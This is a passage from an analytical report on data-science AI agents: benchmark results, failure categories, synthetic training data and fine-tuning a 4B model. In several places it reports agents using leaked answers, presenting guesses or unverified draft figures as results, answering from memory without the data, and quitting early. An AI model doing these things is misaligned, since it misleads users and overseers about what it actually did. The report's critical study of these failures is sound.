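OpenAI also marks entries whose developers acknowledge that their agent used leaked answers. One of these is Disarray, which scored 77.8% in February 2026. PiEvolve's entry is not marked. The four competitions with the most serious leaks could add at most 5.3 points to a score on all 75, so leaks in them account for little of the rise since 2024.

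Smaller models have improved as well. *MLExpert* (2026) tested Nex-N2.5-mini, which has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them at a time. On MLE-bench Lite, it won medals in 47.0% of attempts with a scaffold built for machine learning and in 36.4% with Claude Code. Even the lower figure is about the same as o1-preview's in 2024.

### Agents against people in other competitions

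MLE-bench awards medals by comparing an agent's score with an old leaderboard, and the agent's developers may have spent months preparing for those 75 competitions. DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions for social causes, tested agents without such preparation. In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark describes giving Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 24 hours on each of three past DrivenData competitions. The person running the agents gave no data science advice and mostly just typed "Continue" when an agent stopped.

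| Competition | Teams | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals in photographs | 573 | 51st | 20th |
| Predicting who got a flu vaccine | 2,277 | 251st | 297th |
| Scoring recordings of children's reading exercises | 37 | 33rd | 19th |

Under Kaggle's rules, Codex would have won silver in the animal competition, and Claude would have won bronze, one place short of silver. Neither would have won a medal in the other two competitions, though Claude came fairly close in the vaccine one, where bronze required about 227th place.

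These ranks are for the submissions the agents chose as final, but the agents had often made better ones. Codex's best attempt on the children's recordings would have placed 12th, earning bronze. When Clark let Codex run for nine days, it reached 7th, which would be silver. So even general-purpose coding agents with models from around the time of the DSGym paper could reach medal level, although three competitions are too few to estimate how often.

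People have also used agents to win live competitions. NVIDIA reports that one of its data scientists won Kaggle's March 2026 Playground competition, on predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. The data scientist guided several language model agents, which wrote the code for 850 models, and combined 150 of these in the winning entry. The Playground series also supplies most of the competitions in DSPredict-Easy, where GPT-5.1 on its own averaged the 60th percentile.

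The Kavli Institute for Cosmology, Cambridge, reports a similar success in astrophysics, where a team of mostly students won a first-place award in the first phase of a NeurIPS 2025 competition on gravitational lensing, the bending of light by matter. The team used an AI system called Cmbagent but made important decisions themselves. Both wins show how much agents can help skilled people, but not whether an agent would have won alone.

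Agents that do well on MLE-bench can still fail at specialist work. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, running on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, in medical imaging competitions. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, beating almost none of the human experts. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 had won medals in about two-thirds of its attempts on MLE-bench Lite, so a good scaffold evidently did not make up for missing medical and engineering knowledge.

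## Finding out why agents fail

Together AI and its university partners read records of failed runs and sorted the failures by cause. They used one set of categories for analysis questions and another for Kaggle competitions.

### Sorting failed analyses by cause

For each of four models, the researchers drew 50 failed trajectories at random from the general questions in QRData and DAEval, and another 50 from DSBio. They read each one and chose its main cause from five categories:

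- domain-grounding error: the agent misunderstands a concept, data structure, method or tool that takes specialist knowledge
- statistical knowledge error: it uses the wrong statistical method, misreads a result or makes a mathematical mistake
- planning error: it breaks the task down badly or picks the wrong approach
- instruction-following error: it ignores a requirement or the answer format
- coding error: its program has a bug

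Ordinary misunderstandings and common programming mistakes do not count as domain-grounding errors, even in a biology question.

On the general questions, statistical and planning errors were the most common. On DSBio, domain-grounding errors made up 85–96% of the sampled failures, depending on the model.

The "General" failures come mostly from QRData. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got 97 QRData questions wrong but only 15 DAEval ones, so a random sample of 50 of its errors would include about 43 from QRData. QRData tests statistics and causal reasoning, so it makes sense that statistical errors were common. The sample left out DABStep, whose failures might have been quite different because its main difficulty is a long manual.

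On DSBio, most of the large models failed 51 to 61 of the 90 questions, so 50 trajectories cover nearly all their failures. Luck in the sampling therefore matters little. The 85–96% figure depends mainly on where the researchers drew the line between biology and everything else. (The 85% can't come from exactly 50 trajectories, because each one counts for two points, so at least one model's sample was probably a different size.)

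Other studies find that specialist knowledge is a weak point for agents. In spatial transcriptomics, Workman and colleagues found that agents did worst on steps that need unwritten scientific judgment, such as identifying cell types. *scBench* (2026) reports the same for single-cell data, where agents were nearly reliable at routine steps like normalization. The problem also appears with business data. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that noticed a sharp fall in sales in northern China in early February and attributed it to random variation. An analyst who knew the region would have checked whether the fall coincided with the Lunar New Year.

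### The missing blood cells

One DSBio question asks how much gene activity differs between cells from blood and cells from lung. The agent has to take the 1,000 most variable genes and work out what share of the total activity each gene has in each tissue. This gives two lists of shares, *P* and *Q*. The answer is the Jensen-Shannon distance between them, which compares each list with their average, *M*:

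√(½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)).

Identical lists have a distance of 0. If there were only two genes, with shares of 60% and 40% in one tissue and 40% and 60% in the other, the distance would be 0.14.

Qwen3-Coder opened the file and found five tissue labels: spleen, lung, jejunum (part of the small intestine) and two groups of lymph nodes. No cells were labelled as blood. The agent used the lymph nodes instead and answered 0.1761. The experts had used the spleen, which gave the reference answer of 0.0668. The DSGym paper classifies this as a domain-grounding error, on the grounds that spleen is a common substitute for blood.

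The spleen is a better choice than the lymph nodes because it filters blood, while they filter lymph. But the question is based on a false premise, because the file has no blood cells. An analyst who received it from a colleague would probably write back to ask what to do. The spleen also holds many immune cells that don't circulate, so a result for spleen is not a result for blood. An agent that used the spleen without saying so would have got full marks but misled its user.

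The DSGym paper criticises the agent for making the substitution "silently". The agent did mention it in its reasoning, but couldn't do so in its answer because the prompt for analysis tasks tells agents to give only the answer.

More knowledge of biology might have earned the agent the point, but the main fault seems to lie with the question. To find out whether the model lacked that knowledge, the researchers could ask it which of the five tissues best stands in for blood. Choosing the lymph nodes would mean it did, while choosing the spleen would mean it had the knowledge and failed to use it. They could also rerun the agent's code with the spleen to see whether the substitution explains the whole difference. It may not, because the question leaves other choices open. For example, using logarithms to base 2 makes every distance 20% larger.

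*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) deliberately created this situation by deleting the gene or group of cells needed to answer a question. The Claude models it tested usually spent longer on the altered data and confirmed that something was missing, but most runs still gave the expected answer. In questions about marker genes, which are genes typical of a cell type, agents pointed out the deletion in only 24% of runs and often chose the answer by eliminating the other options. When asked how confident they were, agents gave an average of 69 after a deletion, down from 90 with the data intact, but a DSGym agent has nowhere to record such doubt.

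*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a similar substitution. An agent had to take a figure from a final report but could not open the file. It took the figure from a draft marked as unverified and presented it as the final one without any warning. The agent only had to say which file it had used, so specialist knowledge would not have prevented this.

### Four failures, six labels

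The breast-cell question about ESR1, FOXA1 and GATA3 has no false premise. It compares two cell types, LHS and LASP, which the file labels in a column called "author_cell_type". GPT-5.1 listed the columns and also found two called "LHS_sub" and "LASP_sub". It assumed these defined the cell types, but they hold subtypes within each. It grouped the cells by those columns, calculated the averages and answered GATA3 instead of ESR1.

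The researchers called this a domain-grounding error too, though it was at least as much a failure to check as a lack of knowledge. An agent could have avoided it without knowing any biology by printing the values in "author_cell_type" before choosing a column. Biological knowledge would also have helped, because a biologist would have expected ESR1 and looked again at the grouping.

Two other DSBio failures in the DSGym paper have two labels each, although the method calls for one main cause.

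In one failed task, GPT-5.1 had to find the gene whose activity varied most between donors, allowing for cell type. The question included the formula, which needs only averages and variances. The agent instead tried to fit a regression for each of 2,000 genes across 51,367 cells, and ran out of time. It then answered with the first gene on its list, without calculating any scores. The researchers labelled this a statistical knowledge error and a planning error. Neither label covers the fact that the agent presented a guess as a result, which would matter most to a user.

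In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 had to rank genes in goblet cells, which produce mucus in the gut, using a formula that included the change in activity "vs_others". The agent compared goblet cells in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, with all other types of cell, while the experts had compared them with goblet cells elsewhere in the gut. The researchers labelled this an instruction-following error and a domain-grounding error, but the formula never defines "others".

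None of the five categories covers a faulty or ambiguous question, so every failure counts as the agent's error. For example, the researchers labelled Qwen3-Coder's defensible answer to the Titanic question with the disputed median age as an instruction-following error.

### How reliable the labels are

Because these cases are hard to classify, it matters whether two people would choose the same label. The DSGym paper does not report how many people labelled the trajectories or how often they agreed.

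Simple agreement would be misleading here, because one label is so common. Suppose two annotators each chose "domain grounding" for a random 90% of the DSBio failures. They would agree on whether to use that label in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases by chance alone. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

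If the two annotators agreed in 91% of cases, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.5.

Later studies have reported how consistently failures were labelled, though their methods are imperfect. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) used GPT-5 to label 196 failures of agents that answer questions from databases. When a person labelled 30 of these, 20 matched GPT-5's labels exactly, 3 matched partly and 7 disagreed. The paper's main finding was that agents usually pick the right data but plan or carry out the calculation badly, which fits DSGym's result for general questions. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) had a language model assign up to five causes to each failure. Two passes of the same model over 100 failures agreed with a kappa of 0.76, but nobody compared its labels with a human's.

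Allowing several labels per run would suit DSGym's failures better. The GPT-5.1 run that ended in a guess involved a bad plan, a time limit and an unsupported answer, and each has a different fix.

### Sorting the Kaggle runs

For the Kaggle competitions, the researchers labelled runs by GPT-5.1 at medium effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B. They used four new categories:

- environment access restrictions: the agent runs out of time or tries to install a library that it isn't allowed to install
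- API incompatibilities: its code doesn't fit the installed version of a library, for example because it uses a setting that LightGBM, a popular prediction library, no longer accepts
- low-effort heuristics: it settles for a trivial method
- benign or other: the run succeeds or fits none of the other categories

The same event can get unrelated labels in the two schemes. The timeout that stopped GPT-5.1's 2,000 regressions counted as a statistical and planning error, but in a Kaggle run it would have counted as an environment restriction.

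Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most failures from environment restrictions on the hard competitions, with 37. It had almost none from API incompatibilities, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 often failed because of mismatched library versions. Qwen3 fell back on low-effort methods more often in the hard competitions than in the easy ones.

The 37 cannot all be failed runs. Claude's valid submission rate of 71.4% corresponds to 30 valid files in 42 competitions, leaving 12 without one. If the 37 are separate runs, at least 25 of them still produced a valid file. Even if the researchers labelled all 54 competitions and the other 12 all lacked a valid file, at least 13 of the 37 produced one. The label therefore shows that an agent hit an obstacle at some point, but not that the obstacle decided the result.

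The DSGym paper suggests that Claude writes sophisticated solutions and "frequently misjudges runtime constraints". The criticism is a little unfair, because the prompts don't tell agents how long they have or that they can't install software.

### Eleven identical cars

One hard competition provides street photographs and asks for the position and orientation of every car, as six numbers per car. GPT-5.1 began by calculating the median of each number over the 4,262 training images, and the median number of cars, which was 11. It then tried to count the cars in each image from a set of masks (black-and-white images that mark certain areas), but its code needed cv2, a standard image-processing library that was not installed. The agent tried two simpler measurements of the masks, but these had almost no correlation with the number of cars (−0.006 and 0.034). It gave up and predicted the same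 11 cars, all in the same place, for every test image. The submission was valid and beat 4.57% of the others.

The researchers labelled this an environment restriction, but also described it as an example of simplicity bias, their term for agents settling for a trivial method once it gives a valid result. Neither description covers an earlier mistake. The competition asks about "unmasked vehicles", so the masks mark cars that entrants should ignore, and counting those cars could hardly have worked even with cv2. SciPy, which DSGym's own prompt for analysis tasks recommends, also has a function that does much the same job as the missing cv2 one. The installation problem was therefore real but probably made little difference to the result.

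The agent seems to have given up early. In the published summary of the run, it never tried to learn from the photographs themselves and never estimated how well its 11 cars would score.

### A simple method that worked

GPT-5.1's forecast of Wikipedia traffic has the label "low-effort heuristics", although it ranked just above the middle of the leaderboard. The agent held back 62 days of past data and tested several rules on them:

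| Rule | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last day | 0.462 |
| Mean of the last 30 days | 0.461 |
| Repeat the weekly pattern | 0.416 |
| Median of the last 30 days | 0.404 |

The researchers praise these tests as "a systematic validation framework" and argue that the median, which the agent chose, beat more sophisticated but less stable models. The agent never trained such a model, so its tests don't support that comparison, but placing in the top half shows that the median was a respectable choice.

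The label is still partly justified, because the agent didn't try the obvious next step of combining the two best rules, for instance by taking a separate median for each day of the week. But it did check its work. The car and Wikipedia runs both ended with a median, and only the Wikipedia agent had evidence that a median was good enough. Simplicity and lack of verification are separate problems and should be labeled separately.

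*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover scientific findings, distinguishes several behaviours that DSGym groups under one label. An agent is "lazy" if it runs an experiment on very few samples, and it terminates prematurely if it writes the code but never runs the experiment. A third category is using a different method from the human researchers. The Wikipedia run would fit only this third category, if any.

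### Is it simplicity bias?

The DSGym paper attributes the weak Kaggle results to agents settling for safe solutions. When an agent runs into technical trouble, such as a missing library, it abandons its ambitious plan for a safer one because it favors short runs. Once it has a valid file, it treats the result as final instead of trying to improve it. Together AI's announcement calls this "the path of least resistance".

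On the hard competitions, agents produce a valid file far more often than they beat the median. This gap is the main evidence that they fail for lack of effort, but agents that worked hard and lacked the skill would produce the same gap. Half of all human entrants also submit a valid file and finish below the median, which doesn't show that they made little effort.

Missing libraries and time limits could by themselves explain many of the simple solutions. An agent can lose two hours to a single piece of code that runs too long, and five such losses use up the whole ten hours. After the first, it would be sensible to choose a quick method. The number of environment restrictions in Claude's runs somewhat supports this explanation. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) attributes step limits, timeouts and failures to recover from an error to a poor fit between the model and its scaffold, and counts them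 separately from gaps in skill.

Looser limits don't fully solve the problem. In BixBench3, Edison Scientific let agents install software and gave them 24 hours for each study, but some still stopped before they had finished. Premature stopping was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring runs as in all runs, and it occurred in only one of the 65 highest-scoring runs. The language model that labeled the runs had access to their scores, which may have exaggerated the link.

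The prompt mostly doesn't justify stopping at the first valid file. It instructs agents to build competitive models, try other approaches when one does badly, and submit only when they have enough evidence. But it also lets the agent decide when it is satisfied, and sets no target score. The only check it requires after the agent has written its predictions is of the file's format.

The scaffold is probably the most important rival explanation. On MLE-bench Lite, GPT-5 won far more medals with R&D-Agent, which makes the model propose and test several ideas, than with DSGym's simpler scaffold. Even if hardware and settings account for part of this, GPT-5 was evidently capable of much better solutions than it produced in DSGym, so lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, at least on those competitions. Simplicity bias could still be a cause, but only if it is a habit that a different scaffold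 can largely overcome.

A simple experiment would separate some of these explanations. Researchers could take runs that ended early with a valid file, resume them where they stopped, and tell the agent how many hours remain and that it must keep improving its predictions. If the scores rose substantially, the agent had stopped too soon. If they stayed the same, it had reached the limit of its skill or its software.

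To separate the remaining causes, they could run the same model on the same competitions while changing three things independently:

- whether the usual libraries are installed and the agent can add more
- whether the prompt states the time limits
- whether the agent can stop at will or must first test several different methods

This gives eight combinations. If agents chose ambitious methods as soon as the libraries were available, the environment was the problem. If they still submitted a median with eight hours left, and did better when the scaffold made them continue, simplicity bias would be the best explanation. With 42 competitions and three runs of each, the experiment would take 1,008 runs, which is expensive, but a laboratory could afford it. A dozen competitions would probably be enough to detect a large effect.

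### Whether newer models still do this

The models in DSGym's failure analysis date from 2025. Newer models have fewer crashes and empty answers, but they still skip checks and default to their usual approach instead of following instructions.

Shaked and Nagisetty tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 97 bioinformatics tasks split into 662 steps. The most common failure for every model was to submit far more or far fewer results than the step asked for. In a typical case, an agent had to name the few genes that set each group of cells apart, but returned the same number of top genes for every group. In other runs, agents added their own cut-offs to the one they were given, or tested only genes from a list they had written themselves. Some agents answered from memory without opening the data. This was rare except in Grok 4.3, where it made up half of the failures that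 fitted a recurring pattern.

These findings differ from DSGym's 85–96% figure, even though the tasks come from the same field. Shaked and Nagisetty conclude that agents mainly follow their own habits instead of the instructions. Under DSGym's definitions, many of those failures would be instruction-following or statistical errors. The newer models may know more biology, making their other weaknesses more noticeable. The difference may also come from how each scheme categorizes failures, and only labelling the same trajectories under both schemes would settle it.

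Their agents also had trouble correcting themselves on difficult scientific work. Even when told that an answer had failed and allowed to try again, they passed only 22–34% of steps within three attempts, up from 15–24% on the first. Some of that gain may have come from guessing.

Verification is a weak point outside data science as well. *CLI-Universe* (2026) classified failures on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of general computer tasks done through typed commands. The leading models failed mostly because of poor checking. In 36% of its failures, Anthropic's Opus checked its work too superficially to find the mistake. OpenAI's GPT skipped the check or did it wrongly in 47% of its failures. A smaller, 32-billion-parameter model more often got stuck while doing the task, for example by repeating the same step.

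Rewolinski and others at Microsoft Research found that the confidence agents report is a poor guide to how stable their conclusions are. They also warn that agents can reach overly optimistic conclusions that users find hard to detect. An agent's confidence therefore cannot replace checking the analysis itself, for example by repeating it with a different reasonable method to see whether the answer holds.

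## Producing training data and fine-tuning a small model

Training a model on good runs can change habits such as skipping checks. Records of such runs are scarce because analysts usually publish the finished notebook without their earlier failed attempts. Together AI and its university partners therefore had language models invent questions, solve them in DSGym and grade the results "without human intervention".

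### From a data file to a training example

The process starts with a seed, which is an example question from an existing benchmark. An agent receives the seed without its answer, along with the data files and some background. It explores the files by running code and writes new questions that differ in meaning from the seed. It must also supply a reference answer and formatting rules for each question, so it has to solve the questions itself.

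Suppose the seed is QRData's question about which group in the acupuncture trial had the higher percentage of pain-free patients. The seed is real, but the rest of this example is made up. The agent loads the file and counts 10 pain-free patients out of 43 in the treatment group and 2 out of 46 in the control group. It then asks how many times as likely treated patients were to be pain-free as control patients, to two decimal places. It calculates (10/43) / (2/46) and records 5.35 as the reference answer.

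Next, DSGym starts a fresh environment and has agents attempt the question K times independently. The paper does not give the value of K. The temperature is 0.8 so that the attempts differ, whereas the benchmark tests used 0. If two words have probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, their probabilities at 0.8 are about 74% and 26%.

With K = 4, the attempts might go like this:

- Agent A prints the column names, counts the patients and answers 5.35.
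- Agent B misspells a column name, reads the error message, fixes its code and answers 5.35.
- Agent C recognises the trial, types the patient numbers from memory and answers 5.35.
- Agent D divides the odds instead of the percentages. The odds are the number of pain-free patients divided by the number still in pain, so it calculates (10/33) / (2/44) and answers 6.67.

Another language model then judges each question together with one trajectory. It applies six criteria:

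- the question is clear and solvable
- the question is complex enough to teach something
- the agent explored the data sufficiently
- the code ran, or the agent recovered from its errors
- the code addressed what the question asked
- the final output supports the answer, and the answer agrees with the reference

The judge should accept A and B and reject C, which never looked at the data, and D, which answered a different question. If the judge had checked only the answers, it would have accepted C, and the small model would then have learned to recite results from memory.

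Lastly, a filter based on similarity of meaning removes questions that only reword their seed. The question about the ratio would probably stay, because it asks for a number instead of the name of a group. As the paper describes it, the filter compares each new question only with its seed, so two agents could write almost the same question and both could pass.

### From 3,700 questions to 2,000 examples

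Using seeds from part of QRData and DABStep, the agents generated 3,700 candidate questions. After attempts and filtering, 2,000 question-trajectory pairs remained.

Four attempts at each of the 3,700 questions would have produced 14,800 pairs, of which the filters would have kept 2,000, or 13.5%. A question with two good trajectories could appear twice, so the 2,000 pairs may cover fewer than 2,000 questions, which would put the share of questions that passed below 54%.

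The questions generated from DABStep all use its one set of payment records and fee rules, so the small model is trained heavily on material that some of the tests also use. The training data include no DSBio bioinformatics questions or Kaggle competitions.

In its announcement, Together AI calls DSGym a "data factory". It can also work on existing questions by skipping the first stage and collecting only trajectories. A company with a few hundred past analyses and trusted answers could use it this way to avoid relying on a model's reference answers.

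### What "execution-verified" guarantees

The paper calls the training data "execution-verified", and the ICML summary by Together AI and its partners calls it "execution-checked". The agents ran their code on real files, and the judge checked whether each answer matched both the output and the reference. This should remove most invented numbers and broken programs.

It does not guarantee that the answer is correct. If the agent that wrote the acupuncture question had confused odds with percentages, the reference answer would have been 6.67. The judge might then have accepted Agent D's trajectory and rejected A's and B's. D's code runs without errors, so rerunning it would not reveal the mistake.

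Agreement between two runs is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the runs tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the reference answer and a new attempt are each right 80% of the time, independently, and two wrong answers match in one case out of ten. Both are right in 64% of cases, and they agree on a wrong answer in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4%, so 99.4% of the matching answers are correct. But if the model misunderstands the same 20% of questions in the same way every time, all the answers match and only 80% are correct. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

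DSGym also compared two independent solutions when building DSBio, but used human experts. For the training data, models wrote the questions, solved them and judged the solutions. The paper does not name the judge or report how often a person would agree with it. Checking a random 100 of the 2,000 pairs by hand would have taken fairly little work. If five were wrong, the error rate for the whole set would probably lie between 2% and 11%.

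A few wrong answers need not ruin the training, because a trajectory that ends with 6.67 still contains useful examples of loading a file and counting its rows. Requiring answers to agree probably has a larger effect, since it tends to remove the hardest questions, on which agents seldom reach the same answer twice. The small model therefore trains mostly on work that larger models already do reliably.

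### Fine-tuning on trajectories

A language model writes one token at a time. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to predict each token that a teacher (the model being imitated) wrote in a trajectory, given the tokens before it. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the teacher's token. If training raises *p* from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. This average normally excludes tokens that came from running code, such as a printed table, because the teacher did not write them.

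The researchers used LlamaFactory, an open-source training program, with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Training examples | 2,000 |
| Epochs (passes through all the examples) | 6 |
| Batch size | 8 |
| Gradient accumulation steps | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00002 |
| Warm-up | First 10% of training |
| Schedule after warm-up | Cosine decay |
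| NEFTune noise | 10 |

Gradient accumulation means that the program adds up the corrections from several batches before it changes the model. Here it combines 16 batches of 8 trajectories, so each update uses 128. Six passes through 2,000 examples make 12,000 trajectories, so the training run has about 12,000 / 128 = 94 updates. This assumes that 8 is the total batch size. If 8 is the batch size for each graphics processor and the researchers used eight processors, there were about 12 updates.

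The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model. It rises to its maximum over about the first nine of the 94 updates, then falls gradually towards zero along a cosine curve. The gradual rise avoids large early changes that could damage what the model already knows, and the smaller changes at the end let it settle. NEFTune adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. This makes it harder for the model to memorize the examples, which is a risk when it sees each one six times.

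A known weakness of training agents by imitation is that the model always continues from the teacher's earlier steps in training, but in a real run it has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. Trajectories such as Agent B's help because they show how to recover from mistakes, so it is sensible that the fourth criterion allows them.

The paper's appendix also mentions a second fine-tuned model, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but the main table of training results includes only the 4B model.

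### More turns after training

The researchers compared the 4B model, before and after fine-tuning, with two teacher models by counting the turns in each run and the tokens in each turn on four datasets. After fine-tuning, the model took more turns, and its tokens per turn moved closer to the teachers'.

They interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to break problems into smaller pieces and run code more often, which they think probably helped with complex tasks such as the hard DABStep questions. It could also explain why the DSBio score rose without any training on biology, since looking at a table before using it is useful in every field.

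The counts alone cannot establish that, because a model that imitates long runs will produce longer runs whether or not the extra turns are useful. Grok 4, for example, gained hardly anything from longer runs in Workman and colleagues' tests. The researchers could limit the fine-tuned model to as many turns as the original took. If most of its improvement disappeared, the extra turns were responsible for most of the gain. If the improvement remained, the model had more likely learned better methods or become familiar with the data.

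The choice of teacher may affect this too. A very strong model might go straight to the right calculation without printing anything first, which is efficient but gives a small model little to copy. A slower teacher that inspects each intermediate result could be more useful, even if it scored lower.

### Other data science agents

The DSGym paper's comparison includes two earlier projects that also trained small open-weight models for data analysis. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) presents one of them, DataMind, whose 7-billion-parameter version is in the comparison. At the time, nearly all data analysis agents were proprietary models with elaborate prompts. DataMind's developers instead trained two models on synthetic trajectories, as DSGym does, and added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

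Hugging Face's *Jupyter Agents* (2025) describes an agent that works inside a notebook, where code, results and written explanations appear together. The agent's training data came from notebooks that people had published on Kaggle. These notebooks show what analysts do with data, whereas DSGym uses questions generated by a language model. But published notebooks are cleaned up, so a model still has to generate the step-by-step trajectory.

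The trained Jupyter Agent is the closest match to DSGym's model in the comparison, since it has 4 billion parameters and also belongs to the Qwen3 family. Its documentation, *Jupyter Agent Qwen3-4B Instruct* (Colle, Yukhymenko and von Werra, 2025), advises users to run the model's code in an isolated environment and check all of its conclusions. The same advice would suit DSGym's model, since neither fine-tuning nor a good benchmark score guarantees that a particular analysis is correct.

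### Why reinforcement learning is harder

DSGym's developers did not use reinforcement learning, but they designed the framework to support it. Reinforcement learning is attractive because it lets a model try different approaches and keep the ones that work, instead of only copying a teacher.

A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt earns a reward *r*, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then calculates

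advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the choices in those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing.

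Weak models often fail every attempt at a difficult task. The original Qwen3-4B answered 2.9% of the hard DABStep questions correctly. If it had that chance of success on every attempt, eight attempts would all fail 79% of the time (0.971⁸). A model that succeeds on one attempt in three would fail all eight only 4% of the time. Developers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning and use reinforcement learning once the model succeeds occasionally.

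Long runs make the problem worse. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 30 steps without a mistake in only 21% of runs (0.95³⁰). If one wrong step makes the answer wrong, the entire run gets a reward of 0. The update then discourages the 29 good steps along with the bad one, because the reward doesn't identify the wrong step. Together AI and its partners call this an open problem.

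They also point to the data, because existing trajectories of data science work are few, uneven in quality, and include little specialist scientific work. DSGym's own 2,000 examples also include little of it. DSBio could supply biology questions for training, but it has only 90, and training on them would spoil it as a test.

Computing time is another obstacle for the Kaggle tasks. DSGym limits each attempt to ten hours, so eight attempts at one competition could take up to 80 hours. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing.

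### What developers tried in 2026

*EvoDS* (2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to data science. It trains a manager agent together with the sub-agents it assigns work to. The developers found that the agents coordinated better this way than when ordinary GRPO trained only the manager. That is plausible, because a manager trained alone can learn to work around a sub-agent that cleans data badly, but the sub-agent never improves.

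EvoDS also manages the length of runs by compressing each run's history as it grows and including a penalty in the reward for using too much text. In training, runs became longer at first, as the developers allowed more turns, then steadily shorter as the penalty took effect. Such a penalty saves money, but if it is too large compared with the reward for a better answer, it could encourage the simplicity bias that DSGym identifies as a problem.

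*Tev* (2026) addresses the same obstacles in coding and other long tasks. It adds rewards for progress during a run. In the classic version, a program estimates how close the agent is to finishing and rewards the agent for any change in that estimate. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent gains 0.3, and if it falls back to 0.2, the agent loses 0.3, so it cannot collect rewards by repeatedly undoing and redoing the same step. *Tev* reports that its version made some previously untrainable tasks trainable. It also tries to fill a gap in the training data, since the large collections for agents consisted of short tasks and the long tasks existed only in small benchmarks written by people.

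*SPROUT* (2026) describes a way to restart an agent's runs from the middle. If an agent goes wrong at step 25 of 30, running it eight times from the beginning takes 240 steps, while running it once to step 24 and then trying eight different endings takes 24 + 8 × 6 = 72. Comparing the endings is also more informative than comparing eight full runs, because the endings share the same first 24 steps.

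To restart a run, the software has to restore the agent's environment exactly. *SPROUT* rejects full copies of a virtual machine because saving its memory at every step would take too much storage. This would be even harder in data science because DSGym keeps the loaded data in memory, so 30 copies of a run with a ten-gigabyte dataset could fill 300 gigabytes. The software could instead rerun the earlier code, but that would be slow if the code trained a large model.

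A third approach predicts the final reward before the run ends. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model judge unfinished coding runs using criteria tailored to the task and the stage the agent had reached. In reinforcement learning, their method scored 1.9 percentage points higher than TMax with full runs and used 52.7% fewer tokens across the agent and judge. It also helped choose among eight attempts at software problems from SWE-bench Verified, beating the best alternative by 4.2 points with one model and 2.0 with another.

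Early prediction may work less well for data analysis than for coding. Editing the wrong file is a visible mistake, but an agent that misreads a fee rule can still write tidy code and produce plausible totals. A judge that misreads the rule in the same way would reward the agent throughout.

Another problem with very long tasks is that the record of a run may exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. *KLong* (2026) presents an open-source agent trained for tasks beyond the usual limits on text and time. It clearly outperformed strong alternatives on such tasks, and the improvement carried over to other coding work.

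In DSGym, rewards during a run would probably be easiest to add for Kaggle competitions. An agent can test each new version of its predictions on training data it has held back, and use any improvement as a measure of progress. *MLE-Dojo* already gives agents a score after every submission. Analysis questions have no such running score. For a fee question, a program could reward the agent for finding the right rules before it calculates the total, but somebody would first have to write that check and make sure it accepts every valid route to the answer.

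## Checking the claim that the 4B model is state of the art

Together AI and its university partners have described the results of the fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-DSGym-SFT-2k (the 4B model), in four ways:

- In its January announcement, Together AI claimed "state-of-the-art performance among open-source models".
- In the abstract of the January DSGym paper, the authors wrote that the model "outperforms GPT-4o" on standardized analysis benchmarks.
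- Further into the same paper, they called it "a state-of-the-art small language model data science agent".
- In the ICLR abstract and the ICML abstract, they dropped GPT-4o and wrote only that the training examples "substantially" improve a 4B model.

### The scores

The table gives the percentage of correct answers reported in the DSGym paper. The last column is the unweighted average of the four general sets, leaving out DSBio.

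| Model | QRData | DABStep, easy | DABStep, hard | DAEval | DSBio | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model | 59.36 | 77.78 | 33.07 | 86.19 | 21.11 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, before fine-tuning | 45.27 | 58.33 | 2.90 | 64.47 | 6.67 | 42.7 |
| DataMind-7B | 49.00 | 68.06 | 2.38 | 85.79 | 15.56 | 51.3 |
| Jupyter Agent (4B) | – | 70.80 | 3.40 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 60.24 | 73.61 | 7.41 | 92.26 | 33.33 | 58.4 |
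| Kimi K2 | 63.68 | 77.78 | 28.84 | 92.82 | 43.33 | 65.8 |

The ICML wording is clearly true. Every score rose by at least 14 percentage points after fine-tuning, and the number of correct answers on DABStep's 378 hard questions went from 11 to 125.

### Against Kimi K2 and GPT-4o

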